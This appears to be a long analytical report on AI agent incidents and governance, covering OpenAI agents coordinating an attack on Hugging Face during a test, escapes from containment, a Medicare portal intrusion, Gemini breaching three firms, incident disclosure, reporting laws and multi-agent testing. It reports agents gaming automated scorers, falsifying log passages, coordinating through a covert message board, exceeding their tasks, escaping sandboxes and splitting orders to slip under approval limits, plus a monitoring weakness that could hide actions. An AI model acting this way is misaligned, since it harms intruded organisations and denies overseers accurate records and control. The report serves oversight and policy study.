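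The two August reports also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, because many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This affects the remedy, since protecting the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer. The investigators also understood that OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer. If so, cheating could have counted as success in a test that OpenAI used to judge how dangerous its models were.

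The reports also differ on whether the agents altered the evidence. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records they examined, apparently from agents trying out a method. The two statements may refer to different logs. If not, the disagreement is serious, because OpenAI's new monitoring depends on accurate records of what agents do.

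### Would reading one agent at a time have been enough?

Monitors normally look at a single agent's record. Anderson argues that this can fail because a group of agents may be dangerous even if each one looks safe. His clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, so each agent's record would have shown little wrong.

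The Hugging Face attack was easier to spot. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond their task, but carried on. OpenAI also has an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions by its customers' coding agents. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

Checking even a small random sample of the agents' records would probably have revealed the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the board made up 4% of them, and a random sample of 50 records would have had an 87% chance of including at least one of theirs. The reviewer would also have had to find the relevant passage in a very long record, but software could have helped with that.

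Reading records one at a time would have revealed much less about how large and organised the group was than comparing them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and a resulting failure could look ordinary to anyone reading only that agent's record. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, 9 had done work that traced back to assignments from the same coordinating agent, which a reviewer would have had to compare records to notice.

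Testing agents alone before the exercise, even repeatedly, would also have missed how they behave in a group. Anderson points out that some agents justified continuing the attack on the grounds that their peers were taking part, a reason an agent working alone never encounters.

When agents are supposed to be isolated, though, any message between them is a breach, so a monitor can catch it without understanding what the group is planning. OpenAI's responders had found such a breach on 27 June, but no rule required them to stop the test.

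### The summer pause

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and shut down the service that ran its agents during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training later resumed. On 25 July the company stopped all work with the model mainly responsible for the attack. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family, which suggests it had not known everywhere these models were running.

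On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while the company used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. The pause was a real sacrifice for the company, but it did not halt all research, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some other work had resumed.

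OpenAI's most useful change was to expect staff to justify continuing work after a serious alarm, rather than justify stopping it. In June the staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a serious alarm are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and promised to make clear who may stop an activity, who informs affected outsiders and who approves a restart.

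Much of this was unfinished when OpenAI restarted its largest run, which *Path to Astra* dates to 28 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had described its network restrictions as still under way, and it was still building the tools to halt tests across the company. It had also chosen to limit internet access rather than remove it, so some research could still use the internet case by case.

### The second incident and the wider pause

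On 20 September, a model gained internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. The published accounts don't establish whether this happened in the run that OpenAI restarted in August.

News reports gave different reasons for the pause that followed. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) instead cites OpenAI's incident report, which linked the pause to the escape on 20 September. OpenAI's later statements support TechSpot's account and date the pause from 20 September. The company may have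 stopped some work on the 20th and extended the halt on the 25th.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until 23 October, which may be why Bloomberg still described the restart as recent in mid-November. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as new problems emerge.

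A second incident happened soon after a pause meant to prevent one. The best evidence of why comes from an exercise during the September pause, in which OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from closed test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown flaws and partly through OpenAI's own configuration errors. The work done over the summer had therefore left several ways out. OpenAI had closed the routes that the July agents used, but a new model could look for others.

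Stronger barriers also do little to reduce a model's tendency to look for ways around them. OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment (the model's own aims and behaviour) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI's investigation found that training sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. The company planned to change what it rewarded, but resumed large-scale training before anyone outside could tell whether the change had worked.

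By September, OpenAI had become better at detecting problems with its agents. In July, they were on the internet for 12 days before the company understood what they had done, and it needed Hugging Face's help to work that out. In September, its own monitor caught the model, and OpenAI says the pause began the same day. If TechSpot's headline is right that the "kill switch failed", the response still had a serious fault.

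The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, the central system behind the 35-second shutdown that OpenAI announced in November. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces output, and Control Room denies it if someone has stopped the job. The monitor can also trigger a stop without waiting for a person. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. At the time of the announcement, this last protection covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.

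Control Room would have made it easier to stop the July test, but it depends on a monitor or a person recognising the danger. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

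OpenAI's refusal to resume until it had tested its defences was a better decision than its restart on 7 July after repairing one service. But the company again judged its own repairs. In August it had promised to decide who may approve a restart, yet its October statement, as The Tribune quotes it, doesn't name anyone who approved this one.

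## Who is told when something goes wrong?

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. In other cases the developer has found out first and had to decide whether to tell anyone else. Disclosure is a safety decision because a victim who knows about an intrusion can limit the harm by fixing the vulnerability and looking for further damage.

Suppose a haulage company's agent, built on the hypothetical model Marlow, gets into a supplier's private files while looking for a price. Someone has to notice the intrusion, perhaps in a log that nobody was due to read. Someone must then establish that the agent did it and not a human hacker. People then have to judge how serious it was, whom to tell and when. If a manager judges it trivial, nobody may ever discuss whom to tell.

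The company has reasons to wait. Lawyers may advise saying little, because an early admission can resurface in a lawsuit. Investigators want complete facts before they commit themselves, and executives worry about the company's reputation. But the supplier can act on very little information. "Our agent was in your system on Tuesday, and we are still finding out what it read" is enough for the supplier to take a server offline. If the alarm proved false, the supplier would lose a few hours. Waiting is easier to justify before telling the public, since announcing a security hole before the victim has repaired it could attract criminals.

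### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, which used an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, had been asked to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. OpenAI said it had not authorised these actions (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). It found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records.

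OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The month alone implies at least 44 days from the event to its discovery, and between 10 and 40 days from discovery to notice. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament narrow both ranges. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company therefore took 44 to 55 days to discover the intrusion and another 29 to 40 to report it. (It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so a count in local time can differ by a day.)

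Better monitoring would have shortened the time before discovery, but somebody at OpenAI already knew during the weeks that followed. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he apologised and called the response "not good enough".

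His explanation is plausible, because OpenAI was searching billions of training and test runs. But the extra weeks did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (the details used to log in to a system), but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Either the review found this evidence after the e-mail was sent, or the e-mail was wrong when OpenAI sent it.

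The company also chose a poor way to deliver the news. At 2.42 a.m., it sent an e-mail about a "security vulnerability" to an address where the public can report such flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening, more than five days after the e-mail arrived. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The agency is partly responsible for the delay, but a call to its head of information security would probably have shortened it. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have used more channels.

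Services Australia had its own reasons to be discreet. An internal briefing rated the incident as low impact and noted that it was likely to attract media interest. The head of information security consulted the agency's chief lawyer and wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The site had been offline for three days by then, so disclosure carried less risk of attracting other attackers, but staff were still checking what the agent had done.

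Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting something it could perhaps have kept quiet. Harsh penalties for late reports could discourage developers from searching their old records.

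OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately, even when it has only partial information, and is reviewing tests going back to November 2025. By the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company had also alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another intrusion. This is a large improvement, but it came while Australian politicians were watching the company closely.

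Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". In July, Anthropic disclosed its own test incidents about a week after it began searching for them, but the search missed one from January.

### Telling the victim but not the public

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies while Irregular was testing its hacking ability. Irregular, the contractor also involved in similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told Google in late July. Google says it informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but it made no public announcement until the Wall Street Journal made inquiries, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. The Journal published its report on 18 September, about seven weeks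 after Irregular told Google, and Google confirmed it the same day. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the only developers not to have disclosed a security lapse.

Google said it did not go public because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time once it identified the target as real. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that the model had "acted appropriately". Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The owners did learn about their weaknesses afterwards, as they would from a bug bounty. But the comparison works badly for consent, because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to test its systems, and nothing in Google's account suggests that these three had.

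Judging severity by damage alone also means near misses never count. Google believed the network was closed, but it was open, and the model's own restraint was the last thing protecting three businesses. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in July, so rivals could check their tests without a public announcement. Customers and outside researchers needed one, and they still don't know which version of Gemini was involved.

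OpenAI had disclosed its own incident with Irregular, but it too has left some episodes for others to reveal. In spring 2026 its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. If a company's rules require reports only for certain categories of event, an event outside those categories can stay private without anyone deciding that the public shouldn't know.

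On 16 September OpenAI tried to fill this gap with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require the company to notify outsiders, have no fixed limit. The Medicare intrusion would probably have been a complex case, with no deadline for publication.

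### Whether to call the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a dangerous user before anyone was hurt. In June 2025, it banned a ChatGPT account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal first reported that month that OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the police. In a statement to CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral but decided against one because the activity did not appear to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

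OpenAI chose a strict threshold because unannounced police visits can be distressing and raise privacy concerns. Suppose that a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violence, and that five of the owners will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 100 accounts to the police, including those of two attackers. Under a looser rule, it refers 2,000, including those of four attackers. The looser rule identifies two more attackers, but the company also refers 1,898 more people who would have harmed nobody. Many people would accept that if a referral meant a short conversation, but fewer would if it meant armed officers at the door. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones needed for this comparison.

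The word "imminent" weakens the rule, because someone planning an attack may never type a date or a target. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes a late February letter to Canadian ministers in which OpenAI wrote that it had since made the threshold more flexible for users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. Under the new rule, it would have referred the account to police.

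According to the letter, OpenAI made this change "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked for the date and got no answer. If the new rule was in place by the autumn of 2025, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned, and might then have reported this one to the police in time. No one can know whether the police would have prevented the attack.

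OpenAI also found after the shooting that the killer had opened a second account to get round the ban. It promised better detection of repeat offenders and direct contacts with the Canadian police, and said mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

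British Columbia and a school district have since sued OpenAI over its alleged failure to warn the police (*B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police before Tumbler Ridge*, The Boundary Sentinel). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (*B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, iNFOnews.ca, 2026). In November, a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the killer on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (summarised in Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI failed both to pass on a warning and to stop its own product from helping the killer.

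### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

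- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

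New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's definition of an incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

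| Case | California | New York, had the act been in force | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Gemini | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Arguable under the code |
| Tumbler Ridge | Not covered | Not covered | No duty to warn beforehand |

The American laws probably miss the Medicare and Gemini cases because nobody was injured and neither model is known to have deceived its developer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said the same about the German wiki, telling Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He campaigns for stronger rules, but the wording of the Californian law supports his claim.

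The EU's rules mainly concern models on the European market, so they probably don't cover OpenAI's experimental model. Whether they cover the Gemini case depends on whether that version was on sale in Europe and whether an intrusion without damage counts as a "serious" breach. The American laws would not have applied to Tumbler Ridge, because one user's violent messages are not a critical safety incident. The EU definition includes deaths caused indirectly by an AI system's malfunction, so if the attack had happened in Europe, the November allegation, if true, might have triggered a report, though only after the deaths.

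If the Medicare intrusion had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California. None of these provisions requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, but Services Australia would have gained little from a rule that sent the first notice elsewhere.

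## How does a firm decide that its own agents are safe to run together?

Deployers usually buy their models, so their own safety decisions are mostly about what to connect, what to permit and what to check. Different departments may make these decisions months apart, and it may be nobody's job to judge the agents as a group.

The haulage company that builds its agents on Marlow could get into this position in four ordinary steps. In March its accounts department tries out an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and drafts payments. The finance director approves the cost, and the IT department checks where the data goes. In June the dispatch office buys a second agent to plan routes and book drivers, and gets the same two approvals. In August the drivers' overtime claims keep failing to match their routes, so an engineer lets the invoice agent read the route agent's records. He needs only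 a login, and a colleague issues it the same day. In October the clerk who approves the draft payments falls behind, so her manager lets the agent pay anything under £500 without her approval.

The company has approved two purchases and one spending limit, and by default it has also accepted a combined system in which an error in route planning can send money out of its account without a person seeing it. Nobody approved that system. Each approver answered a sensible question about one tool, and the login looked like routine support work.

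This story is invented, and there is little data on how often real firms go through these steps. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) similarly expect departments to automate their own work separately and then find that their agents have to work together. For example, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with one that grants computer access and another that sets up pay. They offer this as a reason to study such systems and do not measure how common it is.

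### What firms test, and who checks

There is better evidence about how firms run individual agent systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in regular use or in a pilot.

Most of these systems had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigated software faults but could only write a report for an engineer. About half of the surveyed systems mainly served the firm's own staff. Interviewees said they began with staff because mistakes did less harm there and experts were close by. Only about 8% mainly served other software,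 so agents working mainly for other agents were rare in this sample.

Teams tested their agents less thoroughly before launch than these limits might suggest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on A/B tests, users' complaints and monitoring. In many tasks, failures are also slow to appear. For example, an AI agent's mistake in insurance work may be noticed only when a patient's approval is late or the firm loses money. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, although only 31 respondents answered that question.

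These figures show that people often approve what an agent does, but Pan and colleagues' main findings do not cover who approved the system itself. An engineer who accepts an agent's suggested repair, for example, has judged only that repair, and somebody else decided to give the agent access to the servers. Only 3% of respondents ranked governance as their top priority in developing agents, compared with 38% for technical performance. However, the respondents had technical jobs, and colleagues in risk or legal departments might have answered differently.

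The sample probably makes deployers look better than they are. Pan and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and at events for agent builders, and they looked for systems that had reached real users. Firms whose agents failed early were less likely to be included. A survey from 2025 also cannot show whether firms have since relaxed the ten-step limits as models improved.

### What happens to human review when output doubles?

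A human check works only if the person has time to do it. A clerk who approves 240 payments in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If the agents double their output, she has only one minute for each.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity was defined as the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

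The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while reviewers approved about half without comment throughout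 the period.

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89. The other 99 or so received no human review, up from 11, a roughly ninefold increase.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had caught little, and the company lost nothing by dropping them. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and such problems can take longer than a few months to appear.

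The technology chief chose the target and how to measure it, and the company chose to provide AI tools without a spending cap. It is less clear whether anyone decided that software could replace human reviewers, because the researchers worked from activity logs. Managers may have decided that routine changes no longer needed a human reviewer. Or each reviewer, with twice the load, may have left a little more to the software, so that the change happened without anyone deciding on it. The company's measure of success can't be used to tell which happened, because a merged pull request counted the same whether or not anyone had read it.

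The company now had AI tools writing most of its code and other AI software reviewing most of it. This arrangement, which grew out of a productivity target, is close to a multi-agent system.

This evidence comes from one company, where conditions favoured AI. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. They reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors accounted for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Open-source projects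 often depend on volunteers, so that figure is weak evidence about firms.

None of these studies describes an accident. In July 2025 Reid and colleagues noted that firms had publicly reported few failures of agent systems, and attributed this to concern for reputation. The evidence on deployers is therefore much more about how they work than about what went wrong.

### How safe agents can fail together

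Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their guide with support from the Australian government. It covers agents that a single organisation sets up and controls, and leaves out agents that deal with other companies' agents. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and describe six ways a group of agents can fail. Their examples are all hypothetical.

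- In a cascading failure, one agent's error passes down the line. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents then buy the materials, rearrange the factory and book the lorries.
- In a communication failure, two agents use a word differently. After a power cut, one agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger. Another tells the public that the power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
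- In a monoculture collapse, agents built on the same model share a blind spot. Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new type of fraud, and their agreement looks like confirmation.
- Conformity bias means that agents reinforce one another's mistakes. One agent on a planning panel argues for advertising on social media, and the others drop better ideas.
- With a deficient theory of mind, an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do. One agent orders extra stock for an expected rush, while another raises the price so far that the rush never comes.
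- Mixed motives arise when agents have conflicting targets. One agent must keep products in stock and another must save cash. The cash agent starts to require the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into lots of $9,999.

The last example should worry any firm that relies on spending limits. No agent has broken the rule requiring the finance chief's approval, but the orders it was meant to catch no longer reach him. The haulage company's £500 limit has the same weakness. Testing the stock agent alone would probably miss the problem, because the agent has no reason to split orders until the cash agent blocks them.

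### Twelve agents that each work 99% of the time

Suppose the haulage company eventually has twelve agents working in a chain, from taking an order to paying the driver, and each does its step correctly 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, so that one agent's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, all twelve steps go right for 0.99¹², or 88.6%, of orders. About 114 orders in every 1,000 go wrong somewhere, whereas a manager who tested any one agent would expect 10.

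The agents also form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). A thirteenth agent would add 12 more because it could interfere with every agent already there, though the purchasing department would see it as one new tool. The company can limit the twelve agents to 11 direct connections by letting each one pass work only to the next. But if all twelve read and change the same order records, any of the 66 pairs can cause trouble.

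The assumption of independence is doubtful because the agents probably share a model. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed commercial models, and ten named a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Reid and colleagues consider it normal to run every agent on the same model, since that is cheaper and easier to maintain. Even models from different developers may have been trained on much of the same text.

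Shared weaknesses can help a chain finish its work. If all twelve agents failed on exactly the same orders, only 10 orders in 1,000 would go wrong, not 114. But no agent would catch the others' errors. Suppose that 1% of the company's payments are wrong, and that it adds an agent to check them. If the company assumes the checker will miss 1% of the errors, it will expect one payment in 10,000 to go out wrong. If the checker runs on the same model as the payment agent and misses half of the errors, because both misread the same invoices, one payment in 200 will go out wrong, fifty times as many as the company expected.

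The 99% figure may also be too high, because the company probably measured it with correct inputs. In the forecasting example, the purchasing and logistics agents did their steps correctly but used a number that was ten times too large, which an experienced buyer might have questioned.

A firm can check for shared blind spots by giving all its agents the same unusual cases and counting how often they are wrong on the same ones. Using a different model for the checker would help, but the firm would then have two models to test and maintain.

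### Testing the group in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each exposing the firm to more possible harm than the last. In simulations, the real agents work together in an artificial environment. Testers repeat each run many times because the same agents can behave differently between runs. They may also add a faulty agent to see how far its errors spread. Sandbox tests then add realistic conditions. A pilot puts the agents into real use on a small scale, with extra supervision. In full deployment, the firm monitors for known failures and keeps a way to discover new ones. If results at one stage contradict an earlier stage, the firm should find out why before going further.

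The haulage company skipped the first two stages and never tested the two agents together. A week of simulated orders, with some deliberately wrong routes, might have shown that the invoice agent paid for journeys that nobody had made.

The later stages matter because simulations are simpler than real work. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated orders fail and the firm chooses a factor of five, it would plan for 10%. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and the method does not help with failures that never occurred in the simulation, because multiplying a rate of zero gives zero. Reid and colleagues therefore advise testers to provoke rare failures rather than wait for them.

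Pilots can also mislead because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear only when people step back, which is usually the purpose of the full launch. At the haulage company, the clerk who read every draft payment in March may have been correcting errors that nobody recorded. If so, her manager raised the agent's permissions based on results that were partly her work. Before October, he could have asked her how many drafts she had changed.

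Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is in effect a different agent, and they say firms should test again after a software update. Some of the people Pan and colleagues interviewed found that newer models broke their agents, so one team kept old models running alongside the new ones. If the haulage company's twelve agents share a model and the supplier updates it, the company has reason to doubt its results for all 66 pairs.

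The method helps a firm identify failures and estimate how likely they are, but the firm must still judge whether the risk is acceptable. The guide also focuses on unreliable agents and covers capable ones that get around restrictions in less depth. That was reasonable in July 2025, but a year later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by cooperating effectively. Reid and colleagues present their techniques as a starting point in a young field, and offer no evidence yet that firms using them have fewer accidents.

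### What must the person who signs understand?

A manager can sign off a well-tested system without understanding why anyone thinks it is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make that understanding visible. The method was tried on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster. Four people worked on the trial for twelve weeks, playing safety experts and decision-makers.

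RobotCorp first hoped to rely on a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with the company's. The argument did not transfer well to a customer because it concerned use inside Google and depended on Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp would not get with the model. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times what RobotCorp could accept. Several objections to the argument remained unanswered.

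The team then set its own limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent would cause unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm meant any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The team allotted half of this risk to people misusing the agent, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming, but it worked out only the argument about scheming. For most deployers, ordinary mistakes are probably the more pressing problem. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they had no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure.

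To meet the limit, the team narrowed the plan and added safeguards. Only product developers would use the agent. Automated checks would run where the agent could not alter them, and would examine its changes together, because it could spread a harmful function over several changes that each looked harmless. Two people would review any change that affected safety, at first without the agent's explanation, which might sway them. Physical limits on the robots would apply regardless of what the software did. If anyone changed the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent could no longer merge code until the team repeated its tests.

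Most of the evidence that these safeguards would work did not exist yet, so the team changed the decision. The head of product development would now decide only whether to pay for building the safeguards and gathering the evidence, not whether to deploy the agent. Barrett and colleagues consider this the main benefit of their method, because trying to justify the decision changed both the decision and the system. The change was also sensible, because cancelling a project costs much less than recalling robots that already contain faulty code.

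The head of product development would still have to show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the company chose this option over others, such as training its engineers. Nobody can master every detail, so the method lets a decision-maker rely on an expert for some parts, provided they state which parts and why they trust the expert. They must also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must fill the gap, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

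The proposed tests are harder to pass without understanding the oversight argument than simply signing off on it. The decision-maker explains the argument, without notes, to someone who has never seen it. An expert changes one fact, such as the model version, and asks which parts of the argument would fail. Another expert hides an error in the safety case to see whether the decision-maker finds it. In the trial, the person assessing the safety argument admitted being unsure how well the controls would perform and how quickly the company would detect a problem.

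Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but have not tried them on anyone, so no one knows whether they can distinguish managers who understand from those who have rehearsed. The people who assessed the method had also helped to develop it. Role-play also leaves out the pressure of a real firm. A target like the one at He and colleagues' software company would give RobotCorp's reviewers twice as much to read, which would soon make it hard to follow RobotCorp's rule that two people must review each safety-related change.

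A haulage company could not spend twelve weeks on each new connection between agents, but it could use the least demanding parts of the method. Before the engineer got his login in August, a named manager could have written down what the two agents could do together that neither could do alone, what she did not understand about this, and who would disconnect them if something went wrong. The company could also have required her to update the note in October, before the invoice agent started paying without the clerk.

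## Who decides when agents of several firms interact?

When two of the haulage company's own agents interfere with each other, a manager can read both logs, change both agents and switch both off. She no longer has that control over both if one belongs to another firm. Suppose the company buys tyres through a purchasing agent built on the hypothetical model Marlow, and a tyre wholesaler sells through an agent built on a different developer's model. A third company runs the online trading platform that passes on the agents' messages and records their orders. On Tuesday night the agents agree on an order for 400 tyres, and on Wednesday the wholesaler starts loading lorries.

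Five companies now affect whether the deal goes well.

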